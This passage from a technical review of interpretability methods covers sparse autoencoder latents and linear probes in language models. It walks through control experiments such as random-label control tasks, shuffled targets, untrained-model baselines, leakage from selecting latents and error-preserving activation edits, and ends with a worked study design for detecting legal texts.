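Deshpande proves that reconstruction error and sparsity do not determine this quantity. For example, suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), λ is 0.5, and the target is 1 on the first token and 0 on the second. The best ridge probe predicts 0.5 for the first token. If a reconstruction stretches the first vector to (1.5, 0), the best probe then predicts 0.69. If it stretches the second vector to (0, 1.5) instead, the prediction stays at 0.5. Both reconstructions have a squared error of 0.25 and can use one active latent per token, but the first distorts this target, while the second would distort a target that is 1 only on the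 second token.

In this example, the distorted prediction is closer to the true value of 1. The measure counts any change in a probe's predictions, including improvements, so it does not directly measure lost recoverability. It also compares predictions on the tokens used to fit the probes, whereas a recoverability score should be computed on held-out tokens.

Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small after block 8. One SAE in each pair minimized only reconstruction error, and the other also minimized distortion, averaged over random targets. On held-out text, the SAEs trained to minimize both had 10.6 to 11.4 percent less distortion and slightly lower reconstruction error. Ordinary SAE training therefore discards some linear readouts that it could have kept without increasing reconstruction error.

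The gain varied between targets. The new SAE did clearly better on about 67 to 69 percent of random targets, the ordinary one did clearly better on 9 to 10 percent, and the rest showed no clear difference. The information also did not become easier to find in a few latents. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes on five latents had an AUC 0.004 lower with the new SAE.

Random targets are also poor substitutes for sparse latents. The experiment compared predictions within groups of 128 tokens, and a latent that fires independently on one token in 1,000 does not fire at all in 88 percent of such groups. Deshpande's method can give more weight to chosen targets, which reduced the distortion of those targets by about a quarter on artificial data. A natural next step would be to use the activity of real latents as the chosen targets.

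Every probe in this comparison is refitted to the reconstruction. If the reconstruction were only a rotated copy of the original activations, the distortion would be zero, but the original encoder could fail completely because its weights would point in the wrong directions. Anyone testing a compressed or retrained model should therefore state whether they refitted the probe or reused the original encoder. A refitted probe shows whether the information is still linearly readable, while the original encoder shows whether it still lies along the same directions.

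### Training a model to predict latents

*SAE-FD* (2026) uses latents as training targets for a whole language model, to limit forgetting as the model learns a series of tasks. It trains an SAE on the original model and freezes it, then stores some of the model's activations from earlier tasks. During later training, it passes the stored activations and the model's current ones through the same encoder and penalizes differences between the two codes. Because the encoder never changes, this method preserves the latents in their original directions, which is a stricter requirement than keeping them recoverable.

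In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) trained new models from the start of training to predict latents from an SAE on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. At each token, they selected the latents that most influenced GPT-2's prediction of the next token. A linear layer on the new model's hidden state predicted which latents these were. The new model then compressed its predictions into an extra vector and inserted it among its own hidden states.

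A 1.38-billion-parameter model needed 21.5 percent fewer tokens to match ordinary training. In shorter runs, its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 49.7 percent, compared with 48.7 for ordinary training and 49.1 for a model trained to imitate GPT-2's output probabilities. A much smaller model's latents can therefore be useful training targets, though the inserted vectors require extra computation.

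These results measure language modeling, not how accurately the new model predicts any one latent. The training objective also differs from training a separate probe for each latent. It divides a single total probability among all the latents, so the linear layer learns which latents are most likely to be selected, not whether each one fires. Even an ideal predictor would make mistakes, because the selection depends on the actual next token, which the hidden state does not fully determine.

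Training also changed the hidden state to make the latents easier to predict. A high score on this model would therefore not show that language models represent these latents without being trained to predict them. Testing that would require fitting the same linear layer to a frozen model of the same size trained only to predict the next token.

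## What a successful recovery shows and which controls it needs

A probe on a frozen model can show that a latent or a label is predictable from the model's activations. Researchers disagree about whether such a result reveals anything about the model's own computation.

The skeptics' main evidence comes from removing the information a probe reads. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. They then measured how the model's behavior changed. They also deleted the same number of random directions to check that any change did not come merely from losing dimensions. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how much the property matters to the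 model's task. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that probes can be highly accurate even for properties the model does not need.

Defenders of probing can reply that the next layer can at least use a linearly readable property directly. Researchers also need to know where a property is readable before they can test whether the model uses it there. Some applications need only the reading, such as a monitor for harmful requests, which can work even if the model doesn't use the direction the monitor reads. The two sides often defend different claims, so a study should state which claim its test is meant to support.

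### Six claims about a feature

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim. The last column places the tests from earlier sections on their scale.

| Level | Claim | Test that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some reader predicts the feature better than a stated predictor that does not see the activations | A probe that beats a token-identity baseline |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated class of readers recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | Dense and sparse probes; predicting a latent from another layer |
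| 3. Identification | The feature's own direction is known, apart from its sign and scale | Comparing a dictionary with known features |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations | Measuring prediction loss with the reconstruction inserted |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behavior through the claimed pathway | Ablation, steering, or swapping the values for two cities |
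| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | An account of the computation predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to | New interventions with predictions stated in advance |

A result can meet a higher level without meeting every lower one. For example, a later layer may use a feature (level 5) even if no reader recovers its value to the chosen accuracy (level 2). Similarly, readers may recover a feature's values accurately while its direction remains unknown.

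Probing alone can establish level 2 at most. A latent can predict a label well and still mix in a correlated feature, as happens in hedging, so its dictionary column may not be the feature's direction. A successful one-latent probe is easily mistaken for evidence of level 3 because it picks out a single column.

A probe can fail to detect even large differences at level 5. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found French neurons in both small and large models. Shi and colleagues report that removing one such neuron raised the prediction loss by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion.

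### Random labels for each word

Even the lower levels require controls, because a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. Each control tests for a different one of these reasons.

| Control | False explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random label for each word | The probe memorized words |
| Shuffled targets | The score is due to luck or to leaked test data |
| Randomly initialized model | The input and the architecture already make the property readable |
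| Random dictionary of the same size | With so many candidates, one was bound to fit |
| Dense probe with the same pooling | The latents did well because they covered more tokens |
| Hard negatives | The probe detects something that merely accompanies the property |
| Readers of increasing capacity | A low score means that the property is absent |

The best-known control comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. Grammar does not help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy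 on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network scored 0.1 points higher on the real task but was far better at memorizing, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that the representation contains information about grammar.

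Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to access there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no trained weights can solve this control task. The table returns the tag that a word had in the training data and guesses only for words it has not seen. Accuracy on random tags therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can tell words apart, which is a property of the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) supports this argument, finding that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes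 read an untrained model. Low selectivity may thus mean that the representation identifies words very clearly rather than that the probe is too powerful.

In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed measuring how difficult a task is for a probe by computing the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* quotes their figures for one layer, where the difference in difficulty between the real task and a control with random labels is much clearer in bits than in accuracy. Accuracy was 97.5 percent on the real task and 91.9 percent on the control, but the real labels took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470.

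When the target is a latent, the token-identity baseline from the previous section is more informative than random labels, which measure only how well the probe could memorize words. Random labels are still useful for comparing reader classes.

### Shuffled targets and untrained models

Shuffling the targets among all the examples breaks even the link between a word and its label, so a probe trained on shuffled targets should do no better than chance on held-out data. If it does better, test data have probably leaked into training.

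*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used probes on a model with 70 billion parameters to identify the prompts that had led to derailed responses, and compared the results with 200 shuffled runs. In the later layers, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was between 0.83 and 0.87, higher than in every shuffled run. The real result therefore ranked first among 201, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

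This rules out luck, but the probe might only have detected that some prompts were ambiguous. As a control, the same kind of probe was trained on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced such responses, and it reached 0.72. The probe on the larger model scored about 14 points higher, but that may be only because the larger model represents the same ambiguity in more detail.

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one tests a similar explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that random guessing is the wrong baseline, because comparing against it credits the model with structure that was already in the input. The study compares a trained model with copies that have the same architecture but random weights. To test whether a small language model represents the locations of places, it used 100 copies that kept the trained word embeddings but had random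 layers. Any advantage of the trained model over these copies then comes from its layers, not from information already in the embeddings.

Comparing the results with those from an untrained model can matter a lot. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Karvonen and colleagues probed models trained on the moves of chess games. Probes on an untrained model scored 0.89 for whether a player could still castle, because the ability to castle correlates with the move number and with patterns in the notation.

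Comparing with an untrained model does not expose every shortcut, though. At layer 1 of the trained model, where probes found little information about the board, SAE latents seemed to reconstruct the position with a score of 0.52. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces still on their starting squares, so the higher score came mostly from pieces that had not moved.

### Separating training from architecture

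Spiridonov and colleagues provide a good model for a controlled recoverability study, although they worked on image networks and did not use sparse features. They measured how much of a layer's input a decoder can rebuild from the layer's output. For each layer, they compared three encoders on the same inputs: one with pretrained weights, one with random weights, and one trained to make the input easy to rebuild. The third encoder shows how much information a layer of that width could preserve.

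They define learning-attributed recoverability as

$$R^2_{\text{pretrained}} - R^2_{\text{random}}$$

Its average over layers was negative in 10 of 13 networks and ranged from −0.103 to +0.039. Training therefore usually made a layer's input slightly harder to recover, which is plausible for networks trained only to classify images.

The random encoder also helped explain why recoverability differed between two versions of one network. In the last layer, recoverability was 0.98 after training on 10 image categories and 0.75 after training on 100. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the versions was 0.124 with trained encoders and 0.123 with random ones, so it must come mostly from the inputs that the layers receive. Without the random encoders, the difference could have been mistaken for evidence that the trained weights preserve more in the easier task.

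A random encoder differs from a trained one in many ways at once, so the researchers also copied one trained property at a time onto random weights:

- **Singular vectors**, the directions that a weight matrix reads from and writes to, raised recoverability in 11 of 13 networks.
- **Singular values**, which determine how strongly the matrix stretches each direction, lowered it in all 13.
- **Activation sparsity**, copied by matching how often each channel fires, also lowered it in all 13.
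- **Normalization settings**, which rescale and shift each channel, lowered it in 9 of the 10 networks that had them.

These effects can cancel each other out. In ResNet50, the overall difference between trained and random encoders was only −0.003, but copying the singular vectors had an effect of +0.035, copying the singular values −0.021, and copying the sparsity −0.022. A small difference from a random model therefore does not show that training changed little. No single property explained the difference in all the networks.

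The researchers also tested whether their decoders were suitable. They used a linear decoder and then added neural networks of increasing width, and they set two requirements before running the test:

| Requirement | Share of cases required | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The widest decoder changes R-squared by less than 0.01 | 80% | 63% |
| R-squared on shuffled targets stays below 0.1 | 90% | 58% |

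Both checks failed. The first failed only in layers that compress their input, where the scores are the lower bounds mentioned earlier. The second failure is harder to interpret, because shuffled targets should give a held-out R-squared of about zero. Part of the score may come from something other than the link between input and output, such as differences in the average values of the input coordinates.

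Spiridonov and colleagues kept the linear decoder and narrowed their claim to differences between encoders. When they switched from the linear decoder to the widest one, the difference between trained and random encoders kept the same sign in 18 of 20 comparisons, and the median change was 0.010. They treat effects below about 0.01 as too small to interpret, and the average difference falls below that threshold in four of the 13 networks. Setting the requirements in advance showed which claims had to be weakened.

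### Selecting latents inside the training data

Sparse probes need an additional precaution, because the experimenter chooses a few latents from thousands. Suppose there are 100 texts, half of them in French, and 16,384 latents that fire at random on half of the texts. None has any connection to the language. The number of texts that one latent classifies correctly follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The probability that it gets at least 70 right is

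$$\sum_{j=70}^{100} \binom{100}{j}\,2^{-100} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-5}$$

With 16,384 latents, the expected number that reach 70 percent accuracy is 0.64, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − e<sup>−0.64</sup>, or about 47 percent. If a latent being inactive can also count as a sign of French, the chance rises to 72 percent. The best latent typically reaches about 70 percent on these texts but would score 50 percent on new ones.

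Holding out some of the texts helps only if the experimenter selects the latent without using them. If the experimenter ranks the latents on all 100 texts and then sets 20 aside for testing, the top-ranked latent will also be right on about 70 percent of those 20, because its accuracy on them counted toward its rank.

Selecting the latents again within each training set keeps test data from leaking into the selection. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues selected latents on one part of their data, then refitted and scored the probes on another. A shuffled-target control must also repeat the selection after the shuffle. If the experimenter shuffles the labels only after choosing the latents, the control will show chance performance and won't reveal the leak.

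More data also reduce the problem. With 1,000 texts, the best of the 16,384 random latents reaches only about 56 percent accuracy. The problem is also milder with real latents, because most fire rarely and many are correlated. A latent that fires on five of 100 texts cannot exceed 55 percent accuracy in a balanced set.

### Hard negatives and matched readers

A correctly selected latent may still track the wrong property. Hard negatives can reveal this because they lack the property but share what usually comes with it. For a French latent, these could be English texts full of French names, and texts in Spanish or Italian. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the examples must fit the claim being tested. A latent for a grammatical contrast should keep working when the words change, but a latent for a particular word need not.

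*Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model was trained on benchmark questions. Besides a control with randomized labels, it requires comparing the probe with the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. If that classifier does as well as the probe, surface differences are enough to explain the probe's success.

A dense probe with the same pooling and labels shows whether latents that do well add anything to the raw activations. If the latents do badly, the probe helps show whether the dictionary or the model is responsible. In the chess study, the linear probes had an F1 below 0.95 on six of 15 strategic concepts, and the SAEs did worst on the same six. Low scores on those concepts are weak evidence against the SAEs, since the model may not represent the concepts well.

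When a linear probe fails, trying probes of increasing capacity helps show whether the linear probe was too weak. A stronger probe may itself compute the property, so its score also needs to be compared with the score it gets on an untrained model.

### What an edit can show

Claims at level 5 require changing the activations. An SAE reconstructs a vector only approximately, so

$$h = b + Dz + e$$

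where e is the reconstruction error. Suppose the experimenter changes the code from z to z′, for instance by setting one latent to zero. Feeding b + Dz′ back into the model changes the latent but also deletes e, which can itself change the model's behavior, as in the tests on cities. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the error:

$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

Changing one latent from 2 to 0 subtracts twice its dictionary column from the activations and changes nothing else. If the edited latents z′ equal the original latents z, the activations do not change. Other useful controls are edits of the same size to unrelated latents, replacement values that occur in real text, and measurements of behavior that should stay the same.

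Two recent studies used such edits to test latents chosen by correlation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained SAEs on two small Pythia models and looked for latents that fired mainly before a particular next token. It used separate data for training the SAEs, interpreting the latents and testing the edits. The correlation test rejected all 16 artificial control latents, such as random directions. But only 45 percent of the latents tested passed the editing test, in which removing a latent had to harm predictions of its own token more than other predictions. Among control latents with similar activity, 0.5 percent passed. The correlations were therefore informative, but the edits did not confirm the expected effect for most of the latents tested.

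*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared ways of choosing latents. Latents chosen by attribution, which estimates each latent's influence on the output, had larger effects on held-out prompts than latents chosen by correlation. Attribution is therefore a better way than a sparse probe to find the latents the model depends on.

Even a successful edit can mislead, because it may work through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. A vector of two numbers can illustrate it. The first number is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but later layers do not use it. The second is always 0, though changing it would affect later layers. Some other part of the network normally determines the model's output language.

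Now suppose the experimenter edits the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. French text gives h = (1, 0), and English text gives (−1, 0). Replacing the French vector's component along v with the English one produces

$$(1,0) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,-1)$$

The second number is now −1, so the output may switch to English. The direction also separates French from English perfectly, so it passes both a probing test and an editing test, even though the model never uses it to choose a language. Editing the two numbers separately would reveal this, because changing the first has no effect and the second never varies in real text.

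A removal test can also make a feature look unused when the model normally uses it, because the model may store the same information elsewhere. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* found that removing latents for single words significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 single-layer tests. But the damage depended on the SAE. In Gemma-3-1B, the word kept roughly its original rank in the same layer's prediction after removal for 91 percent of the latents in one collection of SAEs and 68 percent in another.

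### Latents that match a feature but never fire

A dictionary column can match a feature's direction exactly even if its latent never responds to that feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy model with 32 features and eight dimensions, which represented 22 of the features well. Bal paired each of these 22 with the SAE column closest to its direction, ignoring sign. Bal called a pair causally inert if the latent never fired when the feature was present alone, in which case removing the latent could not change anything.

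In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 pairs (77 percent) were inert, compared with 2 of 22 (9 percent) in a good SAE. Bal's abstract describes the 77 percent as features that passed the usual test of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but only one of the 17 inert pairs did. In a rerun limited to pairs that passed, 3 of 18 (17 percent) were inert in the degraded SAE and again 2 of 22 in the good one.

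Each of the five inert pairs in the rerun arose because the toy model had stored two features in opposite directions, like the two features in one number discussed earlier. The SAE learned one column for both features, and because latents cannot be negative, that column's latent fired for only one of them. The other feature matched the column almost perfectly but with the opposite sign. Requiring a positive cosine would have excluded all five pairs, so the result partly shows the risk of ignoring signs.

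These latents also show that a latent can be used to edit a feature it doesn't detect. The latent never fired for the second feature, so a monitor based on it would miss that feature. But when Bal forced the latent to a negative value, the second feature appeared in the model's output with little effect on the other features.

Bal also tried the method with 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven concepts matched a column with a cosine of at least 0.5. One of those matches was inert, but seven are too few to estimate how often this happens. Checking whether a matched latent fires on examples of its feature takes little computation and should come before any edit.

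### A complete design for one property

Suppose the property is whether a text is about law, and the model is an open language model with a public SAE. The test could run as follows:

1. **Claim.** State the layer, the pooling, the reader classes and the required accuracy before fitting anything. The claim might be that one latent identifies legal texts as well as a dense linear probe does, to within 3 percentage points.
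2. **Texts.** Collect 4,000 texts, half of them about law, with similar lengths and sources in both halves. Use 2,400 for training, 800 for validation and 800 for testing, with no document in more than one set. An accuracy of 90 percent on 800 texts has a standard error of about 1 point.
3. **Difficult texts.** Build a second test set with hard negatives, such as reports about tennis courts and drug trials, and with legal texts that avoid legal vocabulary. Add a third set from a new source or language.
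4. **Readers.** Train probes on one latent, on 16 latents and on the raw activations, and train a small neural network on the raw activations. Give all of them the same pooling and labels, and select latents using only the training texts.
5. **Controls.** Repeat the whole procedure, including selection, with shuffled labels, a randomly initialized model and a random dictionary of the same size. Also train a classifier on word counts.
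6. **Other dictionaries.** Repeat the latent probes with SAEs trained from different random starting points.
7. **Edit.** Add a prompt such as "This article is about" and measure the model's preference for "law" over other subjects. Use the error-preserving edit to give the chosen latents the values they have on the other kind of text, and compare this with equally large edits to unrelated latents.

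The shuffled labels should give chance accuracy, and any other result means that the procedure has a leak. If that check passes, the probes can have several outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Word counts do as well as every probe, even on difficult texts | The data cannot separate the subject from its vocabulary |
| The untrained model does as well as the trained one | The input and the architecture are enough to explain the score |
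| Every reader fails | There is no evidence of the property at this layer, but a better reader or another layer might reveal it |
| Only the neural network succeeds, and it fails on the untrained model | The information is present but not linearly accessible |
| The dense probe succeeds and the latents fail | The property is linearly accessible, but the dictionary lost it or spread it over more than 16 latents |
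| Sixteen latents succeed and one fails | The dictionary divides the subject into parts, such as crime and contracts |
| One latent succeeds except on difficult texts | The latent detects a cue, probably legal vocabulary |
| One latent matches the dense probe on all three test sets and beats the random dictionary | The property is accessible through a single latent |
| The latents beat the dense probe on the new source | The SAE helped the probe to generalize |

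A single latent's success supports level 2. Similar latents in the other SAEs would be some evidence for level 3, although SAEs can share errors.

If the edit changes the model's answer no more than the unrelated edits do, the model may not use these latents for this task, or the same information may also be elsewhere in the model. If the edit also changes many unrelated predictions, the latents are not specific to law. If it mainly changes the answer about the subject, the latents can influence that answer. A claim at level 5 also requires evidence that the edit works through a route the model normally uses. The experimenter could check whether the later activations that respond to the edit also differ between unedited legal and non-legal texts, and whether blocking them removes the edit's effect. Level 6 would require an account of how those activations produce the answer, tested on edits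 not used to develop it.
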